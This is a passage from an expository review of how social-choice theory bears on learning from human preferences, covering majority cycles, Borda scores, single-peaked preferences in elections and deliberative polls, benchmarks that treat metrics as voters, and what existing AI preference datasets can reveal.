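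Randomness may also be unwelcome when users expect consistent answers. Pásztor and colleagues replace the simultaneous game with one in which a leader responds first and a follower sees that response and tries to improve on it. The leader does best by choosing the response whose worst defeat is smallest. With the 23 voters this is B, which loses only to A, by 12 votes to 11. The follower would answer B with A, A with C, and C with B, so a user who kept asking for another version would see all three. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, the follower's responses beat those of both standard RLHF and Nash learning, while the leader performed about as well as Nash learning. The follower sees another response first, so its results partly reflect the extra computation.

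### Strength of preference

Blue is the majority's favourite in the colour example, but two of the five people rank it last, while everyone ranks red first or second. The majority relation ignores this. Suppose each person values their first choice at 10 points, their second at v and their last at 0. Red is worth 20 + 3v in total and blue 30, so red is better overall if v is more than 10/3. Borda scores treat the ranks as equally spaced, which amounts to setting v at 5. If the three blue voters valued red at only 1 point, blue would be better overall, but Borda training would still favour red.

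Siththaranjan and colleagues explain why the Borda score and total welfare can rank responses differently. Up to scale, a response's Borda score is its average percentile in the annotators' individual rankings, while total welfare averages how much each annotator values the response. Percentiles can approximate these values when the responses are spread fairly evenly from bad to good, but they give too little weight to extreme likes and dislikes. The two measures produce the same order if each annotator's value for a response is that response's average value plus random variation that is independent between responses and has the same well-behaved distribution for all of them.

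Real disagreement may not have this form. In the paper's main example, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most users come from high-income families. Mentioning the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, slightly inconveniences these users but matters a great deal to the others. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 point when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20 per cent gain 20. Mentioning it then gains users 3.2 points on average, yet four in five comparisons favour leaving it out. With only two responses, Borda scores and majority voting give the same result, so neither protects the minority.

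Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method of analysing comparisons can always identify which response has the higher average value, even with unlimited comparisons, because a choice between two responses doesn't show how strongly the annotator prefers one. A developer who wants to count strength of preference has to collect other information, such as ratings, or make assumptions about how preferences vary.

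An agreed axis could block some of the strategic voting that Borda scores allow. If two of the three blue voters falsely rank red last, red's score falls from 7 to 5 and blue wins with 6. The false ranking, blue, green, red, isn't single-peaked on the axis green, red, blue, so a developer who accepted only rankings that fit the axis would reject it. Standard training pools individual comparisons without such a check, so an annotator who falsely marks green above red looks like any other annotator with an unusual preference.

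### Making disagreement visible

A reward model can at least record that annotators disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues train models that predict a range of possible values for each response instead of a single reward. They tested the method on data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels to show which judgements were which. In one version, the responses themselves accounted for 89 per cent of the variation for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent for the two combined.

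They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response to the safe one in 25 per cent of cases. Judging each response by a value near the bottom of its predicted range reduced this to 13 per cent, with a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. Using the low value deliberately gives strong objections more weight, which neither Borda scores nor majorities would do. It could be a poor choice where objections come from a few people with extreme tastes.

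Another way to handle disagreement is to divide the model's answers among the groups. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* points out that if slightly more than half of annotators prefer one of two answers, a model trained with either standard RLHF or Nash learning will always give that answer, unless training penalises drift from the reference model. A proportional rule would give each answer as often as the share of annotators who rank it first, so the colour model would answer blue 60 per cent of the time and red 40 per cent.

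Pooled comparisons generally don't contain enough information to do this. If half of annotators rank ABC and half rank CBA, every comparison is tied. Every comparison is also tied if half rank BAC and half rank CAB, although the favourites are now B and C instead of A and C. The paper's method therefore estimates which divisions of the population are consistent with the comparisons and guarantees each group only a limited degree of proportionality.

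When preferences are single-peaked on a known axis, a choice between neighbouring responses supplies the missing information by showing which side of the gap between them the annotator's favourite is on. In the colour example, nobody prefers green to red and 40 per cent prefer red to blue, so green is nobody's favourite, red is the favourite of 40 per cent and blue of the remaining 60 per cent. Comparisons between neighbours therefore reveal the median favourite and the exact share of annotators who favour each response, which a proportional rule needs, even when no annotator judges more than one pair. Standard training uses the same comparisons to calculate Borda scores and does not benefit from the axis.

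## Rankings from elections, surveys and deliberative polls

People's rankings of parties, films and policies are almost never exactly single-peaked, but majority cycles among them are rare. Both can be true because single-peakedness is only one of the patterns that rule out majority cycles. Weaker patterns also rule them out, while allowing many voters to have unusual rankings.

### Exact fits

PrefLib is an online library of preference data that Nicholas Mattei and Toby Walsh started in 2013. Fitzsimmons and Lackner tested all 379 of its profiles in which voters ranked every alternative but could declare ties. They found no profile in which some way of breaking the ties would make one axis fit every voter. They don't find this surprising, because a small change in one voter's ranking can rule out such an axis, and some profiles contain more than 25,000 distinct votes.

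Film ratings give a similar result. *An Empirical Study of Voting Rules and Manipulation with Large Datasets* (Mattei, Forshee and Goldsmith) derived several million elections from ratings that Netflix had released for a competition to improve its recommendations. The paper argues that Netflix users, unlike people answering a random survey, have a reason to report their real preferences. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (Boehmer and Schaar, 2022) reports that Mattei found only 0.03 per cent of elections with three or four films to be single-peaked. An election with three films is not single-peaked if each film is some viewer's least favourite.

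Boehmer and Schaar collected 7,582 "elections", though most are sports results, music charts and rankings by statistical indicators, not human votes. They drew 500 profiles from each of 12 datasets, with 15 alternatives and 30 voters per profile. Only 1.3 per cent of these profiles were single-peaked, 2.3 per cent single-crossing and 1.6 per cent group-separable. All but two of the 79 single-peaked profiles came from weekly rankings of martial arts fighters, with each week as a voter. The rankings change little from week to week, and the sampling could pick the same week more than once. Voters who nearly agree will often produce a single-peaked profile even if no common axis shapes their rankings, so these profiles are weak evidence of an axis.

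### Measured distances

Preferences might still be nearly single-peaked. Boehmer and Schaar measured how many voters or alternatives they would have to delete from each profile to make it single-peaked. They also report a study by Sui and colleagues (2013) of ballots from the 2002 Irish general election.

| Data | Profiles | Alternatives | Voters per profile | Deletions needed for a single-peaked profile |
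|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish general election, 2002 | 2 | 9 | over 10,000 | more than 95% of voters |
| All 12 of Boehmer and Schaar's datasets | 6,000 | 15 | 30 | typically about 23 voters or 10 alternatives |
| Popular songs: days of one month in one country | 500 | 15 | 30 | 5 alternatives or fewer in half the profiles |
| Popular songs: countries on one day | 500 | 15 | 30 | at least 21 voters or 9 alternatives |

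The Irish figure is better than it looks, because an axis for nine candidates permits only about 1 in 1,400 rankings. An axis that fitted just 1 per cent of voters would still fit about 14 times as many as it would if the ballots were random. But no single axis describes these voters. Even when Sui and colleagues allowed several axes and required each ballot to fit only one, they needed more than 36 axes for one set of ballots and more than 263 for the other. The ballots come much closer to being single-peaked in two dimensions, but that is a weaker condition and doesn't prevent cycles. Elkind and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Przedmojski that found some datasets close to single-peaked, typically ones with few alternatives.

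The two sets of song rankings come from the same Spotify data. Listeners in one country play much the same songs from day to day, but favourites vary between countries. Here too, the distance from single-peakedness seems to depend mainly on how much the voters agree.

### How often cycles occur

Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, looked for cycles in 253 national elections held in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021. They used post-election surveys in which people rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. The surveys had an average of about 1,730 respondents per election. A respondent who gave party B four points, A two and C one counts as ranking them BAC. Equal ratings count as ties, and parties that a respondent didn't rate are ranked last.

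A cycle prevented a Condorcet winner in none of the 212 parliamentary elections and in only one of the 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011. Even that case is doubtful. When Barbaro and Kurella drew 10,000 new samples from the Peruvian respondents, only about a quarter contained a cycle. Weighting the respondents to correct for under-represented groups removed the cycle altogether.

They also checked every set of three parties or candidates, including those ranked below the winner. Of the 8,099 triples, five contained a cycle. If the respondents had chosen strict rankings at random, about 700 would have contained one.

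However, ratings are an indirect source of rankings. A coarse scale produces many ties, and Barbaro and Kurella note in an earlier draft that ties make cycles less likely. To check whether ties explained their main result, they broke them by adding random noise of up to 1.1 points in either direction to every rating, and repeated this 10,000 times for each election. In four elections, cycles appeared in more than 5 per cent of the repetitions. This suggests that ties don't explain the result, but noise can't recover a real preference that the scale was too coarse to record.

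The surveys also leave out some contests in which cycles might occur. Most US presidential elections are missing because respondents rated only two candidates, and treating each country as one district hides any cycles among local candidates. The data also exclude two likely cycles that earlier researchers had found in national elections, in Denmark in 1994 and the United States in 2016. Desai and Kalandrakis (2025) also found weaker evidence of outright winners in a study of 196 parliamentary elections. In most of these elections, no party beat all the others, but in every one at least one party lost to none.

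Michel Regenwetter and colleagues examined ballots from five-candidate presidential elections at the American Psychological Association and found no evidence of restricted domains, according to Boehmer and Schaar. Popov, Popova and Regenwetter later searched the association's ballots for cycles. They found that 6.7 per cent of the elections in one dataset had no Condorcet winner, but the share was below 0.3 per cent in every other dataset.

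Cycles are more common in some kinds of data. In Boehmer and Schaar's collection, 86 per cent of profiles have a Condorcet winner, and another 8 per cent have an alternative that loses to none but ties with at least one. In the remaining 6 per cent, every alternative loses to another, which is possible only if there is a cycle. That last share rises to about 35 per cent when the alternatives are cities and the voters are 12 quality-of-life indicators. These indicators often conflict, and some rank the cities in nearly opposite orders.

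In both collections, Borda scores and majorities also sometimes pick different winners, which matters because reward-model training tends to follow Borda scores. In Barbaro and Kurella's elections, 93.4 per cent of Borda winners were also Condorcet winners. Among Boehmer and Schaar's profiles with a Condorcet winner, the Borda score selected that winner in 88 per cent of all profiles and 77 per cent of those from Formula 1 races.

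### Why unusual rankings rarely cause cycles

Suppose 101 voters rank a left-wing party A, a centre party B and a right-wing party C.

| Ranking | Voters | Reverse ranking | Voters | Left after cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 26 | CBA | 22 | 4 with ABC |
| BCA | 16 | ACB | 11 | 5 with BCA |
| BAC | 17 | CAB | 9 | 8 with BAC |

All six rankings occur, so the profile isn't value-restricted, let alone single-peaked. One voter in five ranks the centre party, B, last. Majority voting still produces a consistent ranking of B, then A, then C, because B beats A by 55 votes to 46 and C by 59 to 42, and A beats C by 54 to 47.

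The last column applies Elsholtz and List's test, under which a cycle can occur only if the voters left after cancelling opposite rankings hold all three rankings of a Condorcet cycle. Here the remaining rankings are ABC and BCA, which belong to one Condorcet cycle, and BAC, which belongs to the other, so neither is complete. The same is true whenever BCA is more common than ACB and BAC is more common than CAB, meaning that in each pair more voters rank the centre party first than last. This condition rules out a cycle whatever the exact numbers, even if every possible ranking has some voters.

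The Dutch election of 2017 had the closest three-way contest in Barbaro and Kurella's data. Among the centre-left D66, the conservative VVD and the green party GroenLinks, fewer than 20 per cent of respondents ranked D66 last. D66 beat the VVD by 342 respondents to 327, and the VVD beat GroenLinks by 376 to 368. A cycle would arise if GroenLinks overtook D66 while the other two results stayed the same, or if both of those results were reversed while D66 still beat GroenLinks. Barbaro and Kurella calculate that the second case could take 16 extra respondents who all ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last, although only 50 of the 938 respondents held that ranking. They also report that the existence of a Condorcet winner was robust to resampling the respondents.

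Political ideology probably produces much of this balance. Barbaro and Kurella found that respondents gave lower ratings to parties further from their own position on a left–right scale, and that this distance accounted for about half of the variation in ratings. Ideology can't be the whole explanation, because about half of the elections needed three dimensions to describe the ratings, and preferences in three dimensions can easily form cycles. In an earlier draft, they noted that the data contained almost no cycles, so they couldn't test what prevents cycles by comparing elections with and without them.

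The findings may therefore not carry over to alternatives that lack an ideological ordering. National parties compete for voters partly by taking positions on a left–right scale, and most voters know roughly where the main parties stand. Responses sampled from a language model aren't positioned in this way, and annotators usually haven't seen them before judging them.

### Deliberative polls

Discussion can bring preferences closer to single-peakedness. In a deliberative poll, organisers interview a random sample of the public, then invite the respondents to spend a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning experts. At the end, the participants answer the same questions again. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) compares rankings before and after discussion in nine such polls, some of which covered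 more than one issue.

They measured proximity to single-peakedness as

S = m/n

where n is the number of participants and m is the largest number whose rankings fit a common axis. S is therefore one minus the share of voters that we would have to delete. It can't fall to zero if everyone has a strict ranking. With k alternatives, each ranking fits a share 2^(k−1)/k! of all possible axes, so the best axis must fit at least that share of participants. The minimum is 0.67 for three alternatives, 0.33 for four and 0.13 for five.

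A high value of S makes cycles less likely but doesn't rule them out. If 50 voters rank ABC, 50 rank BCA and one ranks CAB, S is 0.99, but there is still a cycle because A beats B by one vote, B beats C by 99 and C beats A by one.

The table gives the results for all 13 issues, with averages where several polls asked about the same subject.

| Subject | Polls | Participants per poll | Alternatives | S before | S after |
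|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing tax revenue, New Haven | 1 | 132 | 4 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Electricity policies, Texas | 6 | 175–232 | 4 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Electricity goals, Texas | 3 | 216–232 | 4 or 5 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Airport service, New Haven | 1 | 132 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Australian head of state | 1 | 343 | 3 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| British monarchy | 1 | 258 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Across the 13 issues, S rose by 0.10 on average. The largest increase was for a proposal to share property-tax revenue among the towns around New Haven, Connecticut. The options had an obvious order from least to most compulsory: full local control, voluntary agreements between towns, state incentives to share and a state requirement to share.

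The last three subjects in the table had already received much public attention, and their average S barely changed. List and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people had already discussed these subjects in everyday life. But all three had only three alternatives, so the lowest possible S was high and S had less room to rise. To check whether this explained the result, List and colleagues expressed S as a share of the possible range above its minimum. The pattern remained, with an average rise of 0.21 for the seven least familiar subjects and a slight fall for the three most familiar.

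### Agreement on what an issue is about

List and colleagues explain the increase by what they call meta-agreement. People who disagree about which option is best may still come to agree about what the choice involves. In their example, participants discussing energy first realise that the main question is how to weigh cost against pollution. They then learn that coal is the cheapest and dirtiest option, wind power is the most expensive and cleanest, and natural gas is in between. Finally, each participant picks a favourite and ranks the others by how far they lie from it on this axis. Someone who cares most about pollution would rank wind first, then gas, then coal, and someone who cares most about cost would rank them in reverse, but both rankings fit the same axis.

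The paper attributes to Ian Shapiro the objection that discussion may simply make people agree about the options themselves. List and colleagues tested this with an index equal to the chance that two participants drawn at random, with replacement, have the same first choice. The index rose for only four of the 13 issues and fell by 0.05 on average, so participants didn't generally converge on a favourite.

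This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the index ignores everything below first place. Suppose participants come to agree that two of the four options are better than the other two, but split over which of those two is best. The index may fall, yet all their rankings fit an axis with the two better options in the middle. In one Texas poll, the best axis had the same order before and after discussion: fossil fuels, wind or solar power, conservation, and buying electricity from elsewhere. That axis would fit anyone who preferred the middle two options to the outer two, even though it doesn't run from cheap to clean. A high S therefore doesn't show that people share an understanding of the issue.

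Some of the increase may also come from people settling on a single first choice, since by the paper's definition a ranking can be single-peaked only if it has one. In three of the Texas polls on electricity policy, 451 of 678 participants had a single first choice before the discussion and 655 did afterwards. The number whose rankings fitted the best axis rose from 264 to 355, but as a share of those with a single first choice it fell from 59 to 54 per cent. The New Haven result on tax revenue is much stronger, with the same share rising from 57 to 82 per cent.

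Jonathan Aldred also suggested that participants may merely copy the rankings of politicians they trust. If the politicians' rankings fit an axis, their followers' rankings will too, without the followers thinking much. Against this, List and colleagues point out that participants learned a good deal, and that S rose by 0.15 on average among those who knew most at the end but by only 0.05 among the rest. But this comparison isn't an experiment, so the better-informed participants may have differed from the rest in other ways that affected how they responded to the discussion.

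In an experiment within the New Haven poll, half of the participants discussed the airport first and tax revenue second, and the other half did the reverse. In both groups, most or all of the increase in S on tax revenue occurred while the group was discussing it. This is good evidence that discussion caused the increase, but it doesn't distinguish meta-agreement from the other explanations, since people could also copy others or settle on a favourite during a discussion.

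## Language-model benchmarks in which metrics are the voters

*Beyond Arrow*, by Polina Gordienko and three co-authors, tests domain restrictions on data about language models. The voters are metrics, such as accuracy, running time and output length, and the alternatives they rank are the models. Because the voters are not people, the results are not direct evidence about human judgements of AI outputs.

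Before *Beyond Arrow*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) treated a benchmark as an election in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, with tasks as the voters, and applied Arrow's theorem. They showed that adding weak models to a leaderboard based on win rates can change the order of the strong ones. *Beyond Arrow* examines whether real benchmark data have enough structure to avoid such problems.

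### A cycle among three models

HELM is a Stanford framework for testing language models under uniform conditions. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) describes the framework's version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. On the formal logic questions, three metrics rank three models from 2023 and early 2024 as follows.

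| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (65%) | Qwen1.5 (49%) | GPT-3.5 (40%) |
| Time per answer | Qwen1.5 (0.32 s) | GPT-3.5 (0.41 s) | GPT-4 (0.49 s) |
| Output length | GPT-3.5 (1.00 bytes) | GPT-4 (1.17 bytes) | Qwen1.5 (2.00 bytes) |

The three models form a Condorcet cycle, in which GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length.

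The cycle rests on very small differences. The expected answer in HELM is a single letter, so output length reflects little more than whether a model adds an extra character. If we ignored length, GPT-4 would tie with both other models and the cycle would disappear. Running time is also an unreliable voter. According to Stanford NLP's metric definitions, it depends on the particular deployment, so the same model could be faster on another company's servers.

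*Beyond Arrow* finds at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects, but this count does not measure how common cycles are within a subject. The search covered 20 sets of three metrics and, for each of them, every set of three models with complete data. A subject counted if any combination produced a cycle. There are 1,540 ways to choose three models from 22, and about 86 of these would form a cycle if three metrics ranked the models at random.

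### The main test

The main test uses six metrics: running time, output length and four measures of accuracy. The first accuracy measure requires the model's output to match the correct answer exactly. The second ignores minor differences in formatting, the third accepts a match with the beginning of the correct answer, and the fourth does both. The four measures can rarely differ much when the answer is a single letter.

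There are 42 ways to choose three or more of the six metrics. The study combines each of these with 83 sets of three to nine models, 23 hand-picked and 60 random. This gives 3,486 configurations, each with one profile per subject, or 198,702 profiles in all.

| Property | Share of HELM MMLU profiles | Share of random profiles of the same sizes | Configurations where it holds in all 57 subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
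| Single-peaked | 69.1% | 34.7% | 40.9% |
| Group-separable | 76.9% | 36.6% | 34.7% |
| No two metrics disagree about more than one pair | 28.1% | 5.4% | 13.2% |
| Majority relation is transitive | 93.65% | 66.64% | 78.4% |

A transitive majority relation is a ranking, possibly with ties. The last column matters because the study combines the 57 subjects' majority rankings into an overall ranking with a generalised median, which is well defined only if every subject yields a ranking.

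That column is also sensitive to ties. Metrics often give two models the same score, and the main analysis then ranks them alphabetically. Metrics that tie the same two models therefore all rank them the same way, which creates agreement that isn't in the scores. With ties broken at random instead, the share of configurations that were single-peaked in all subjects fell from 40.9 to 30.3 per cent, and the group-separable share fell from 34.7 to 24.7 per cent. The shares of individual profiles changed by no more than two percentage points.

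The gap between 93.65 and 66.64 per cent partly reflects the makeup of the metric sets. In 32 of the 42 sets, more than half of the metrics measure accuracy. If those metrics agree, the majority ranking is the accuracy ranking, regardless of the other metrics. Sixteen sets, some of them among the 32, contain an even number of metrics. In these sets, random rankings produce many ties, which can make the majority relation intransitive even without a cycle. This partly explains the low random baseline.

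With three metrics there are no ties, and the comparison is cleaner. It then depends heavily on the number of models.

| Models | Single-peaked, HELM MMLU | Single-peaked, random | Transitive, HELM MMLU | Transitive, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92.6% | 77.8% | 98.3% | 94.4% |
| 5 | 58.8% | 11.0% | 94.0% | 67.6% |
| 9 | 22.6% | 0.004% | 80.0% | 14.2% |

When a set has only three models, most random profiles also pass both tests, so the evidence of structure comes from the larger sets. However, 60 of the 83 sets have only three or four models, and one has nine.

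### Accuracy against efficiency

The results for three metrics look very different when we separate them by what the metrics measure.

| Metrics | Single-peaked profiles |
|---|---|
| Three accuracy metrics | 99.98% |
| Two accuracy metrics and one efficiency metric | about 82% |
| One accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics | 39.79% |
| Three random rankings | 46.13% |

Three accuracy metrics rank models almost identically, so it is easy to find an axis that fits all three rankings. Replacing one of the metrics with running time or output length leaves roughly two different rankings. Any two rankings of three models fit a common axis, so only rankings of four or more models can fail to fit one.

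When the three metrics are accuracy, running time and output length, their rankings can differ substantially, and single-peaked profiles are slightly less common than among random rankings. This is probably because strengths trade off against each other. A profile isn't single-peaked if some three models each come last among the three on a different metric. If the least accurate model is usually fast, it is less likely to come last on speed too, so three different models come last more often than they would by chance. In the formal logic example, GPT-3.5 is the least accurate, GPT-4 the slowest and Qwen1.5 the wordiest.

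A regression in the study is consistent with this. With other features held fixed, including an efficiency metric cut the odds that a profile was single-peaked by a factor of more than 200, and each additional model cut them by about 90 per cent. An increase of 0.1 in the average correlation between the metrics' rankings, on a scale from −1 to 1, nearly doubled the odds. Including an efficiency metric had a similarly large effect on the odds of group-separability, but the same increase in correlation raised those odds by only about 8 per cent.

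Whether the profiles are single-peaked also depends on which models are compared. An early version of the study ranked four models (GPT-4, Qwen1.5, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B) by two accuracy metrics and running time, and the profiles were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. When three more strong models were added (a second version of GPT-4 and two Claude models), the profiles were single-peaked in only three subjects. The paper suggests choosing a set of models that represents the trade-off. But someone who needs to choose among the strongest models can't replace them with weaker ones to make the rankings easier to combine.

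Restrictions sometimes hold even when the metrics conflict. On questions about human ageing, the newer of two GPT-4 versions is the most accurate, GPT-3.5 is the fastest, and the older GPT-4 gives the shortest answers. The older GPT-4 comes second on accuracy and speed, so the three models can be placed on an axis with it in the middle, and it is the Condorcet winner. A restriction is most useful when accuracy, time and length each have a different best model. Among 760 such profiles, 256 (about a third) satisfied at least one of the study's restrictions.

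### Metrics that differ by one swap

*Beyond Arrow* also defines a restriction based on how closely the metrics agree. A profile is distance-restricted to degree p if no two metrics disagree about more than p pairs of models. The paper proves that when p is 1, the majority relation is always transitive.

To see why, suppose that two metrics disagree about a single pair of models, X and Y. No model Z can lie between X and Y in the first metric's ranking, because reversing X and Y would also reverse the order of Z and at least one of them, so X and Y must be neighbours. A third metric that disagreed with the first about a different pair would disagree with the second about both pairs, which the restriction forbids. Every metric therefore has either the first metric's ranking or the same ranking with X and Y swapped.

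All the metrics order every other pair the same way, so the majority does too. Because X and Y are adjacent, the majority can order them either way, or tie them, without creating a cycle.

The result doesn't extend to p = 2, since any two of the rankings in Condorcet's cycle disagree about exactly two pairs. The restriction is also narrow, because a profile that satisfies it with p = 1 contains at most two different rankings, which differ by one swap of neighbours. Such a profile is single-peaked and group-separable, so the theorem adds a guarantee only when the number of metrics is even, where those two restrictions allow inconsistent ties.

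### When no restriction holds

The study repeated its tests on two collections of datasets for conventional classifiers, programs that sort data into categories. In the PMLB collection, the voters were accuracy and two measures of robustness, and 7 of 63 datasets gave single-peaked profiles. In OpenML, the voters were accuracy, training time and running time on test data. None of the 80 datasets gave a single-peaked profile, and only four gave a group-separable one.

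A benchmark designer can still use majority comparisons in many of these cases. The study's diagnostic procedure separates what is necessary for publishing a full ranking from what is necessary for choosing one model:

1. Test whether the profile satisfies a restriction. If it does and the number of metrics is odd, the majority relation is a ranking.
2. If it doesn't, compute the majority relation anyway and check whether it is transitive. If so, it can serve as a full ranking.
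3. If it isn't transitive, look for a Condorcet winner. This is enough for choosing a model, but not for ranking the rest.

The table shows how often each step succeeds with three metrics, which for HELM MMLU are accuracy, time and length. The last column gives the probability of a Condorcet winner for three random rankings of the same number of models.

| Data | Profiles | A restriction holds | Majority relation is transitive | Condorcet winner | Condorcet winner by chance |
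|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | 4,731 | 65% | 81% | 84% | 89% |
| PMLB | 63 | 27% | 81% | 95% | 80% |
| OpenML | 80 | 5% | 50% | 76% | 76% |

The procedure is useful because 744 of the 1,650 HELM MMLU profiles that satisfied no restriction still had a transitive majority relation, and another 140 had a Condorcet winner. But a high success rate isn't necessarily evidence of structure, since OpenML has a Condorcet winner exactly as often as random rankings would, and HELM MMLU has one slightly less often. Only the PMLB metrics, which all measure aspects of accurate prediction, produce one clearly more often than chance.

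If there is no Condorcet winner, majority comparisons don't settle the choice, and the designer needs another rule or different weights. Giving accuracy three votes in the formal logic example would break the cycle, but only because accuracy would then outvote the other two metrics on every pair. Single-peaked and group-separable profiles stay free of cycles under any weights, so a leaderboard with such data could let users set their own weights.

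A transitive ranking may also be fragile. The study varied each model's running time independently by up to 10 per cent in the 3,825 HELM MMLU profiles with a transitive majority relation. The winner was certain to stay the same in 86 per cent of these profiles, and the whole ranking in 67 per cent.

### From metrics to human judges

Structure was most common where the metrics ranked the models almost identically, which is also where the choice of voting rule matters least. Four versions of accuracy, for example, would give almost the same leaderboard under Borda, majority voting or a simple average. Zhang and Hardt also found, in 18 benchmarks with tasks as voters, that the more the tasks' rankings differed, the more the overall ranking shifted after changes that should have been irrelevant.

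Agreement among voters can also produce a clear winner without any axis. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) treats the 57 MMLU subjects as voters, ranks 22 models by accuracy in each, and finds a Condorcet winner. It finds another among 4,507 models with 24 reasoning tasks as the voters. This is less surprising than it would be for unrelated voters, because models that do well in one subject tend to do well in others.

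The theorems apply equally to human judges, but the percentages don't. A benchmark designer chooses which metrics vote and can include four that measure the same quality. Each metric represents one criterion, whereas a person usually weighs several. People's rankings could therefore be more structured than those of metrics, because the rankings of annotators who weigh the same two scores differently are always single-crossing, even if the two scores rank the responses in opposite orders. But a metric averages a model's performance over many questions, while an annotator judges individual responses and may be careless or inconsistent.

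A metric can't misreport its ranking, but a developer can manipulate the scores it records by training a model on the test questions. Gordienko and colleagues calculate that a typical model would need such training in 29 of the 57 subjects to avoid losing a majority comparison to any other model, compared with 16 to reach the highest average score. Strategyproof rules don't prevent this, because they only remove a voter's own incentive to misreport its ranking.

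Studies of human judges can have the same problem as the accuracy metrics, because annotators who follow detailed instructions about what to reward may produce nearly identical rankings. A useful test would compare their rankings with random ones that disagree about as much.

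## Human choices and rankings of AI outputs

Public datasets contain hundreds of thousands of choices people have made between AI responses, but hardly any of these choices could show that people's preferences are not single-peaked. Data are evidence that preferences are single-peaked along an axis only if they could have shown otherwise. Whether a dataset could do so depends on what its annotators report and how many of them judge the same responses.

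### Which data could rule out an axis

A choice between two responses never rules out an axis, because both possible rankings of two alternatives fit every axis. A full ranking from a single annotator always fits at least one axis, the one that orders the responses from that annotator's best to worst.

Favourites alone can't rule out an axis, however many annotators report them. If an annotator's favourite is X, then on any axis we can complete their ranking by listing the responses to the left of X, nearest first, and then those to the right, nearest first. Each top segment of this ranking is an interval of the axis, so the ranking is single-peaked. We can do the same for every annotator.

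If we already know the axis, a person's favourite narrows down the rest of their ranking. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) points out that a favourite at one end leaves only one possible ranking, while a favourite in the middle leaves a number that grows exponentially with the number of alternatives. With four responses, a favourite at either end leaves one ranking, and a favourite in between leaves three.

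*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) splits 3,144 choices among four responses into 9,432 pairs. This adds no information, because the three pairs from each choice only show that the chosen response was preferred to the other three.

Least favourites are more useful. Only a response at one end of an axis can come last, so no axis fits if three annotators each name a different worst response. Full rankings are more useful still, because just two can rule out every axis if they cover at least four responses. If two annotators rank four responses at random, the chance that no axis fits both rankings is one in six.

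When researchers fix an axis in advance, one person's ranking can be enough to show that not everyone has single-peaked preferences on it. Someone who ranks a 200-word answer below both a 50-word and a 500-word one doesn't have single-peaked preferences over length. For questions with a numerical answer, *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) develops a test in which one respondent answers the same questions repeatedly under different constraints. If someone with single-peaked preferences has an ideal length of 200 words, they should choose 300 when the only options are 300, 400 and 500, so choosing 500 would show a second peak.

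### What the existing datasets contain

To train InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI asked labellers to rank four to nine responses at a time. Few of the possible rankings of nine responses fit any given axis, so having even a few labellers rank the same nine would severely test whether a single axis fits all their rankings. But in the basic procedure that Conitzer and colleagues describe, only one person ranks each set.

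PRISM, a 2024 dataset, contains scores that 1,500 people from 75 countries gave to responses from 21 language models. A person's scores for several responses to one prompt form a ranking, possibly with ties. However, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) lists only one annotator per prompt for both PRISM and HH, an older Anthropic dataset of 169,352 choices between two responses.

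Zhang and colleagues released a dataset, Community Alignment, partly to fill this gap. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses, so researchers can study disagreement about a single prompt. But the annotators only picked the best of four responses, so the data can't rule out that their preferences fit an axis.

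Two smaller studies had several people judge the same set of outputs. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) had small groups rank the same statements, written by an AI system called the Habermas Machine. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had three Malaysians accept or reject each of three responses to a prompt.

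| Data | What each person reports | People per set of responses | Could refute a given axis | Could rule out every axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | Better of two | 1 | No | No |
| InstructGPT | Ranking of four to nine | Usually 1 | Yes | No |
| PRISM | Scores for up to four | 1 | Yes | No |
| Community Alignment | Best of four | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts | No | No |
| Malaysian study | Accept or reject each of three | 3 | Yes | Yes |
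| Habermas Machine | Ranking of four | About 5 | Yes | Yes |

PRISM could therefore still show whether people have single-peaked preferences over length.

### A survey with a balanced option

Before collecting Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. They wrote 60 everyday prompts and prepared four responses to each. Two responses expressed opposite values, a third was balanced, and the fourth was the default answer of a Llama model. Each participant saw 20 prompts and chose one response to each, so about 5,000 people responded to each prompt.

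Most of the sets varied along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with economic and physical security to concern with individual autonomy. On the first dimension, for example, a secular choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5 and a traditional one 0. Each participant's score was the average over prompts, excluding those where they chose the default answer.

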